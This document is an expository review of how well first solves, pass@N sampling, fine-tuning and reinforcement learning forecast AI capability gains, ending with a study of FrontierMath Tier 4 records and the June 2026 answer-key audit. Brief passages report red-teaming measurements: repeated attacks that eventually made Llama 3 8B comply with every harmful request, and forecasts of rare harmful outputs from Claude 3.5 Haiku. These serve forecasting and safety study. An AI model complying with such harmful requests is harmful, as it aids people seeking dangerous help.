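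A continuous measure can also move too late to give a warning. *Minimal pairs* are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one ungrammatical. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how much more probability a model assigns to the grammatical sentence as training proceeds. For most grammar rules, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout and didn't indicate when the model would learn each rule.

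### Lucky training runs

Most studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds, changing only the *random seed*, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds for each model size, training small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

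As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of seeds that succeeded rose gradually, and the average over all seeds mostly did too. A researcher with one seed per size might see a leap or a fairly straight line, depending on luck. The split between successful and failed seeds remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so the metric didn't cause it.

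One change was abrupt even across the whole population of seeds. No seed succeeded with fewer than three layers (or, in a separate series, a width of less than two units), but some did at that size. In this experiment, then, the first success from any seed marked a real change in what models of that size could learn, and it came well before the leap in the typical model.

Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead erased and retrained part of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times. MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training text. The resulting models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or more every time. Blind guessing gives 25%, and the models near 0% were failing to produce a valid option, so much of the split among the smaller models concerns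 answer format. It is weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. As of November 2026, it was still unclear which leaps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

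### First solves as an all-or-nothing metric

A first solve is a very strict all-or-nothing metric, because a proof with one unrepaired gap counts the same as a blank page and only the best attempt matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes pass-or-fail scoring in general as a threshold on a hidden, continuous measure of quality, which an attempt must exceed to pass.

The effect on first solves is easy to calculate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard tasks, and the quality of a system's attempts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The threshold for success is four units, average quality rises by exactly one unit a year, and the testers make 32 independent attempts at each task:

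| Average quality | Average score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 52 |
| 3 | 16% | nearly 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 |

First solves arrive in a burst, about 48 in the second year and 48 in the third, although the system improves at the same pace throughout. The burst is not evidence that progress has sped up, but it is a reason to expect a sharp rise in the average score, because most of that rise is still to come when half the tasks have been solved for the first time.

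In this example, average quality rises in a straight line, so a forecaster who could measure it directly could predict both the burst and the later rise in the average without using first solves. First solves help only a forecaster who can see only passes and failures. This is often the case with open mathematical problems, because there is no known correct solution to compare an attempt with, and grading a partial proof takes an expert.

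The experiments with random seeds suggest another way to misread a first solve. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with some skill, and seven companies each train one model. The chance that at least one of the seven has the skill is then 52%. If a model either has the skill or lacks it, one that has it may solve the task almost every time. Repeating the attempt would show that this model solves the task reliably, but not that the next model will solve it. Testers would have to try several separately trained models to find out how common the skill is. Real companies also use different data and methods, so chance is not the only reason their models differ.

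### When only a complete answer counts

For many users, leaps under exact match are what matters, even if they result from the choice of metric. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that doesn't run is of little use to someone who can't fix it. Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric for unscrambling words. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgments of quality also have thresholds.

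The definition of emergence combines two separate claims: that an ability appears suddenly and that its appearance is unpredictable. If the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59% between two generations of models, users experience a sudden improvement even if the error per digit fell smoothly. This may also be a capability jump. Smooth progress on a finer measure can undermine only the claim that the jump was unpredictable.

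Not every user needs a complete answer. In the earlier ten-step example, a system with a 90% success rate per step usually fails the task, but on average it gets only one step wrong, provided that one error doesn't spoil the later steps. A specialist who can find and fix that step benefits from the system long before it can work alone. For such users, the system's usefulness rises more smoothly than its all-or-nothing score.

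### How well finer measures predict scores

Forecasters could largely ignore first solves if finer measures predicted all-or-nothing scores well. The simplest such measure, average loss on ordinary text, predicts them poorly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. A task that was predictable in one experiment could be unpredictable in another with slightly different answer choices or models.

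Forecasts of task accuracy are better when they use more detailed information than average loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks. Its inputs were the accuracies from the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities that the model assigned to 256,000 individual pieces of text. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Standard curves based on average loss were off by 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss.

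Hu and colleagues also trained a version that saw only past accuracies, which makes it possible to test the detailed probabilities as a leading indicator. Averaged over the ten benchmarks that the paper lists separately, this version was off by about 2.1 points, and adding the detailed probabilities reduced the error to 1.8. On MMLU, the gain was less than a tenth of a point. A version that saw past accuracies and average probabilities did worse than either, at 2.8. The detailed probabilities improved the forecasts on average, but most of the accuracy came from past scores.

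These conditions helped make past scores informative. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and many of the tests were multiple-choice, where even a weak model's score can change. When all models score near zero, past scores provide almost no information.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, designed a method for that situation. They give the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each next token, with extra weight on informative tokens such as rare words. The idea is that a model may assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution before it can produce them itself. They tested the method on 18 models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, using solutions written by stronger AI models.

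The best combination of these measurements had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the combination. The correlation was 0.54 for the best single measurement and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate test, the method predicted accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

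Ranking models correctly is easier than predicting when a score will rise above zero, and Patel and colleagues did not test their method against a record of first solves. For benchmarks with known solutions, the method is still a promising alternative to watching for first solves, because it gives graded scores on tasks that no model has yet solved. It can't be used on an open problem because it needs a written solution, which may not exist until a model solves the problem.

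## Experiments on rare successes: repeated sampling and further training

Testers can measure progress even on a task with no written solution by running a model thousands of times and counting the successes. Repeated sampling experiments show how well this method detects improvement before the average score changes. Other experiments train the model further to show when rare successes become reliable and when they disappear.

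### Measuring tiny success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced PassUntil, a method that samples a model's answers to a task until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated pass rate is 0.005%. The researchers stopped at 100,000 attempts if nothing had passed. Their smallest models would have scored zero on an ordinary test, but with PassUntil the researchers measured pass rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily as the models grew.

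To turn these rates into forecasts, they assumed that a model's loss on each token of the right answer shrinks as a power of its size. The pass rate of a model with N parameters is then:

pass rate = e^(−c / N^α)

The constants c and α come from fitting the curve to small models. The curve stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, although the constants never change. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, fitted the curve to those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of a model with 2.4 billion:

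| Test | Actual pass rate | Prediction from a curve for each task | Prediction from one curve for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Reasoning about dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

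The first prediction, the most accurate of the four, was off by 0.05% of the true value. The emoji prediction was 19% too high. On some hard tasks, the small models passed too few times to fit a curve, so the researchers also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

The extrapolation was only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and roughly 2.6 times the training compute. That model still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The experiment therefore shows that tiny pass rates can predict slightly larger ones, but it didn't test whether they can predict when a model becomes reliable.

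PassUntil also tends to overestimate the success rate because it stops sampling at a success. If the true rate is one in 10,000, stopping at the first pass gives an average estimate of about nine in 10,000, and stopping at the second gives about two in 10,000. Stopping at the first pass exaggerates the weakest models' rates the most, which can make progress look slower than it is.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual rule from four examples. On five of them, improvement sped up more than the curve allows, and the other three had too few measurable points to tell. The researchers could fit these results only afterwards. They also proved that if each step of a task follows the curve, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the curve, so having many steps can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms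 for a task and that a faster-improving one takes over, but they tested this only loosely. A forecast that extended the early pass rates on such tasks would be too low.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists PassUntil alongside newer methods that predict a hard ability from simpler tasks. It reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than other abilities, but not completely unpredictable. The 2026 method of Patel and colleagues doesn't need thousands of samples, but it does need a written solution.

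### How solves accumulate with more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) ran models up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%.

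More attempts don't always help. All eight Pythia models failed each of the programming problems in all 10,000 attempts, which suggests that their chance of solving any given problem was below about 0.03% per attempt. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

The most useful result for forecasting is that pass@N curves have nearly the same shape for models from the same family. When Brown and colleagues plotted pass@N against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves differed mainly by a sideways shift. If a small model needs 100 attempts to match a larger model's score with one attempt, it will need about 1,000 to match the larger model's score with ten. A weak model's score over many attempts therefore roughly indicates the average score of a stronger model in the same family. However, the curves don't show whether the two models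 solve the same problems, and a developer may train its next model quite differently.

A rare success is also useful only if someone can recognise it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or a scoring model. Programs that check proofs or run code avoid this problem, so first solves should be easiest to use in fields that have such checks.

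Very hard tasks slow the growth of pass@N on a whole benchmark. Suppose a model has a reliability of 10% on half the tasks, 1% on a quarter, 0.1% on an eighth, and so on. About 45% of the tasks remain unsolved after 30 attempts each, 23% after 300 and 11% after 3,000. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves most of the next group, which is half the size of the one before.

In their 2025 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this explanation using Pythia's attempts at 128 mathematics problems and attempts to make leading chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. Individual problems and requests followed exponentials, while most averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose curve fell faster than a power law. Attackers eventually got it to comply with every request, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

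Forecasters can use the spread of success rates across tasks to correct for the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to these rates, taking into account the number of tasks with no successes. The fitted distribution predicts how many more tasks the same model would solve with more attempts. If a new model solves many more than that, it is probably more capable. In simulations where the true power law was known, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages.

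### Predicting successes too rare to observe

To forecast rare outputs, Jones and colleagues converted each prompt's probability p of producing a particular output into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they drew a line through the top ten scores and extended it.

The earlier figure of 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten came from one group of tests. Across all the settings in which Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful output, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line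 method.

Those tests used the probability that the model assigned to one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for words that signalled useful instructions. In three of four cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The same approach might predict how many more problems of a given kind a model would have to attempt before it solved one. The problems would have to come from the same source, because Jones and colleagues didn't test changes in the type of prompt. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The approach doesn't predict how much the next model will improve.

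### How training uses a rare success

First solves could lead average scores because of a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

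Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one attempt in a group of eight is correct. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training strongly favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then gets no reward signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

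*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed because the model never solved the chosen task, and its reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. According to *POPE* (2026), when a model's chance of solving a task is close to zero even over many attempts, training longer or on more problems at once doesn't fix this.

The first few successes can matter a lot for training while hardly changing the average score. If a model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will contain a success. At 5%, about a third will. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that a model with 5% reliability on a task can easily fail eight times in a row, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. So the model can already solve some of the tasks that look unsolved during training,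 though only occasionally.

A success can also reinforce the wrong method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a bad strategy earns the reward half the time. A model that starts out favouring this strategy can get stuck on it and never learn the one that always works.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied first successes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. In one continuation of the training, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved.

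Chance could explain many of these changes. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 1%, it has about a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. If testers run two sets of 64 attempts, the problem will appear to go from unsolved to solved about a quarter of the time, and from solved to unsolved equally often. A first success in training is weak evidence of learning unless the success rate keeps rising afterwards.

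Failed attempts may give a signal before the first success. Early in its failed answers, when it was still choosing an approach, the model tended to show more uncertainty on problems it later solved than on those it didn't. The two groups of problems overlapped on this measure, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat it as a calibrated forecast.

### Does training add new solves?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. They tracked Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems as it trained on them:

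| Training steps | Solved on one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The average more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solved at least once fell slightly. The large gap between the two figures before training did indicate that the average could rise. The gain carried over only partly to 821 similar problems that the model hadn't trained on, where pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

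Training did not make every rare success reliable. On another mathematics test, it increased the number of problems that the model solved almost every time, but also the number it never solved. Training can apparently make a model use its usual approaches more often and stop using unusual ones that occasionally worked.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original model solved 19 of those. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts.

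If this training can only improve performance on problems the original model sometimes solves, a record of the model's rare successes shows which problems it could learn to solve reliably. Otherwise, average scores could also rise on problems it had never solved. Researchers have disputed this limit on several grounds since 2025.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@N credits a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong. When the measure also required correct reasoning, the trained models outperformed the original models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest solved problems. They found at least one valid solution from the original model for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six contest problems.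 Those samples are small, but the same pattern appeared on programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck.

The type of task matters too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites a study in which long training expanded what a model could solve on letter puzzles it had initially done badly on. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages reached a 100% success rate on a family of artificial problems designed to require an unfamiliar strategy. Both kinds of task differ from the familiar mathematics on which Yue and colleagues found a limit.

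Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained a small Qwen model only on mathematics problems that were hard for it. As training continued, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved but forgot how to solve some easier ones, so its overall pass@128 fell. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has less to forget, so newly solved problems raise the total.

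Problems chosen because a model failed them will usually produce a few successes when tested again, even if the model hasn't changed. Chance can't explain all the new solves here, because their number kept rising with training and rose much less when the model trained on all the problems. However, a problem that a model solves 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of staying unsolved in 128 attempts. Some of the "new" solves may therefore be problems that the original model could already solve on rare attempts.

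Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding outside help. In each of three rounds, they selected about 20 problems near or beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that developers can get past the limit, and it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a teacher's solutions add new abilities.

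Zhu and colleagues changed the training method without using a teacher. When every attempt in a group failed, their method penalised some failures more than others, based on the early uncertainty described above. It raised the original model's pass@256 from 73% to 80% on the 2024 AIME contest and from 40% to 53% on the 2025 one, gains of two and four problems. On two other tests, pass@256 fell below the original model's.

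The 2025 limit therefore describes standard training on familiar tasks better than training in general. A rare success is good evidence that a model will become reliable at that kind of task when developers can check solutions automatically and intend to train on it. Without an automatic check, this form of training can't use the success. When developers use a teacher or a better method, a lack of earlier solves isn't strong evidence that average performance will stay the same.

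### Looking for an ability before the first solve

Testers can sometimes detect an ability earlier by helping the model, even when its score without help is zero. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested a model on 98 mathematics problems it had never solved, giving it for each one a simpler subproblem that called for a skill used in the original problem's solution. With this help, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%.

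In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, meaning they trained existing models further on examples of a particular task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at an earlier stage of its general training than the same model given only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move that point earlier still.

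They measured how the point at which models begin to improve moved with different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to the handful in an ordinary prompt. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, all near chance on four standard tests, they predicted when larger models would begin to improve. They then left out the later versions of the small models to see how early the method worked. It predicted successfully up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics problems, but only about 2 times ahead on tests of common sense and grammar.

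The researchers also tried APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved just 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that scores would most likely start to rise sharply at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the ability's development.

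A fourfold increase in compute gives little warning if developers scale up quickly. In their later forecasts, Patel and colleagues covered an 18-fold increase, but they predicted scores later in training rather than the point where improvement begins. Fine-tuning requires many examples of the task but no successes, so testers can use it while every model still scores zero.

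## A benchmark record: which FrontierMath problems were solved, and when

Most forecasters can't fine-tune a model or run it thousands of times, so they work from published scores. These rarely show whether a model solved tasks that no model had solved before. FrontierMath is an exception because, from October 2025 to March 2026, Epoch AI reported both the best single-run score on the hardest problems and the number of those problems that at least one model had ever solved. We can therefore check how well past solves predicted the next record.

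### Tiers and scoring

Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath originally contained 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4, launched in July 2025, added 50 research-level problems. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and scores models on the rest. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, describes its problems as ones a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. It also reports a feeling when FrontierMath launched in late 2024 that models would score below 5% for years, but they reached 10 to 25% within months.

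A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, which makes repeated testing practical but also lets a model earn the point with a shortcut.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access could have inflated its models' scores, but Epoch AI found no sign of this when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the other 20.

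### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

For its October 2025 study, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3:

| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

GPT-5's pass@N rose by 5.4 percentage points with the first doubling of attempts but only 1.5 with the last. Epoch AI estimated that one more doubling would add half a point and that the score would level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent followed the same pattern, rising from 27% to 49% over sixteen runs, and more runs might add perhaps another six points. By contrast, some earlier experiments had suggested that each doubling adds about the same amount, in which case enough attempts would eventually solve everything.

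Models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. To estimate how high this share could go without better models, Epoch AI added about seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, then six more for all the other models. This gave a ceiling of 70%, which it described as guesswork. It attributed another 10% of the problems to mistakes in the benchmark and concluded that the last 20% were probably out of reach.

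Epoch AI thought the share of problems that any model had ever solved gave a more concrete view of the future than the trend in average scores. It projected from that trend that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, more than double the record at the time. It considered this believable because models had together already solved almost that many problems at least once, and further training might only need to make those successes reliable.

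The argument depends on later models reliably solving what earlier ones solved once, and results on Tier 4 support that assumption. The ceiling depends on most of the unsolved problems having been unsolved because they were hard, but an audit in June 2026 showed that this was badly wrong.

### Did solved problems stay solved?

The record on the original version of Tier 4 runs for ten months:

| Date | Best single run | Problems solved at least once |
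|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (launch) | about 5% | 3 |
| October 2025 | 13% | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| January 2026 | 31% | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| March 2026 | 38% | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| May 2026 | 48% | 25 of 48 (52%) |

The launch figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report. The October figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the March figures from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) set the May record. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pursue several lines of work in parallel and review the results. The May total of 25 problems ever solved follows from the paper's account of which problems were newly solved.

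Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) but only 4 of the other 35 (11%). If its 15 successes had been spread randomly across the 48 problems, the chance of solving at least 11 of the 13 would have been about four in a million.

The May run gave nearly the same result. The AI co-mathematician solved 20 of the 22 problems that some system had solved before (91%) and 3 of the other 26 (12%). This is stronger evidence than the January run because the May system ran on a Google model, whereas OpenAI's models had set the records in January and March. Some of the agreement in January came from comparing closely related models. For example, a version of GPT-5.2 with a different setting had already solved one of the 13.

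If one model solved a problem, that was therefore a good sign that the next leading system would too. The percentages probably overstate how well a typical first solve predicts another, though, because models had already solved some of these problems several times. Even the same model may not repeat a success. In October 2025, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight in total, so only four problems were solved in both runs.

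### Did first solves forecast the next record?

GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 9 problems to 15, a gain of six compared with the previous gain of three. If it had solved only the 13 problems that had been solved before, it would have scored 27% instead of 31%. Four of the problems it solved were first solves, which couldn't have predicted the rise because they happened at the same time.

The earlier solves may still have helped to predict the size of the new record. A forecaster could have guessed that the next record run would solve as many problems as all previous models had solved between them:

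| Record run | Previous record | Solved by any model before the run | Solved in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 19 | 22 | 23 |

The previous record in the last row is GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 39.6% in April, taken from *FrontierMath Tier 4* by LLM Reference, a site that compiles model scores.

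This guess from the ever-solved count misses by two problems, then none, then one. It does better than adding the previous gain to the previous record, which misses by three every time. But it does no better than ignoring first solves and adding four problems to each record, which misses by two, one and none. A forecaster would not have known in advance to add four, but the ever-solved rule wasn't one that anybody had committed to in advance either.

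Three records are too few to settle the question, particularly as *AI co-mathematician* acknowledges that its system probably used more computing per problem than the systems tested before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19% on the same problems, so the way the system ran the model, including the extra computing, added 29 points. Most of that gain came from problems that other systems had already solved.

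The ever-solved count also became less useful as the best runs approached it. In October 2025, the gap between the two measures on Tiers 1 to 3 was 28 points, so models could improve a lot just by becoming more reliable. By March 2026, the best run on Tier 4 had solved 18 of the 20 problems ever solved. Solving all 20 would have added only four points, so any larger gain had to include problems no model had solved.

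### What the solves consisted of

The count gives every solution equal weight, but some required more mathematics than others. According to QbitAI, the solutions to the three problems solved by the time Tier 4 launched relied on correct but insufficiently justified assumptions. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, told Epoch AI that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. These solutions were valid, but they were weaker evidence that the models could find the intended arguments.

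In a preliminary analysis of one problem first solved in March, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have located a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. The problem's author didn't know of the preprint. The rules allow models to look up papers, and finding the right one is a useful research skill. But if the analysis is correct, the problem was easier than its author believed, and the solve is a poor guide to performance on problems for which no such paper exists.

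By contrast, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass that no model had solved before, he suggested a different and harder version, and the model solved that too. Trying a variation is an easy way to check whether a first solve reflects a method that carries over to similar tasks, although one example is weak evidence of how often it does.

### One success in eleven attempts

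The best-documented first solve on Tier 4 is of Bartosz Naskręcki's seven-step problem, which is in arithmetic geometry. In March 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on the whole tier, and one of those runs solved it. The eleven attempts that Naskręcki analysed were apparently the original run and the ten extra ones. The answer is a large whole number. These are the results of the ten failed attempts:

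| Step | Fully found | Partly found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a simpler structure | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key quantity | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive related objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the conditions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final sum | 0 | 1 | 9 |

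Naskręcki gave each attempt one point for a complete step and half a point for a partial one. The failed attempts averaged 2.2 out of 7, and the best reached 4.5, though the marks in the table average 2.9, so the scale is only approximate. All ten scored zero on FrontierMath. Three of them had guessed an answer by extrapolating from small cases and were only 6.4% to 6.8% too high, but they scored the same as the two that answered 0.

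Partial marks would have shown, before the model first solved the problem, that it could make a start. They would also have shown that the main obstacle was the last step, which was completely missing from nine of the ten failed attempts. But this kind of marking requires the official solution, and Naskręcki did it with help from an AI coding tool after the problem had been solved.

The results also contradict the assumption that the steps are independent. Over all eleven attempts, the rates of complete success on the seven steps multiply to about one in 90,000, but one attempt completed all seven. Fully recognising the special class in step 3 may make the later steps much easier. If so, a forecaster who multiplied the separate rates would have expected the first solve far too late.

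In the successful attempt, the model labelled its answer "our best guess", so it had not confirmed that the answer was correct. This success raised the share of the 48 problems solved at least once by two percentage points, but it raised the average score over the eleven attempts by only about a fifth of a point.

### The audit of June 2026

Some problems had gone unsolved by every model because of errors in the benchmark. According to QbitAI, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an independent review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one. In May, Epoch AI announced that it had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

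The final figure was 42%. It comes from Epoch AI's own page for the corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, which lists the changes:

| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That makes 147 faulty problems out of 350. When Epoch AI estimated the ceiling in October, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10%, which it thought was cautious.

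When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly scores zero, and running it again doesn't help. Other errors are less damaging because a model can still get credit if it reads an ambiguous question the way its author did or repeats the author's mistake. If errors were as common among the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as in the full set, about 166 of them were sound. Models had solved 165 by October 2025, so if they never got credit for a faulty problem, they would have had almost nothing left to solve. They presumably did get credit for some, but the 70% ceiling still partly reflected errors in the answer key.

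Faulty problems also exaggerated the gap between previously solved and unsolved problems in the direct test on Tier 4, because a problem that no model can get credit for always stays in the unsolved group. About 18 of the 48 private problems were probably faulty. If all of them were among the 35 that no model had solved before January, then GPT-5.2 Pro solved 4 of the remaining 17, or 24% instead of 11%. The same adjustment raises the May figure from 12% to 38%. Both adjusted rates are still far below the 85% and 91% for problems that some model had already solved.

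The date of a first solve depends on correct grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grading fault had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. When Epoch AI fixed the fault in January 2026, the earliest model to gain credit was GPT-5 Pro. Its solve had gone unnoticed until then, so anyone using first solves to time a forecast would have had the wrong date.

### Scores on the corrected problems

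Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed similar after the audit but scores rose for all models. GPT-5 Pro gives a rough idea of the effect on an older model. It solved 6 of 48 problems on the original Tier 4, and the extra credit from January raised its score to about 15%. On the corrected version it scored 19.5%, as LLM Reference reports from Epoch AI's data. Some of the difference may be chance, since the model's two runs in October had solved different problems.

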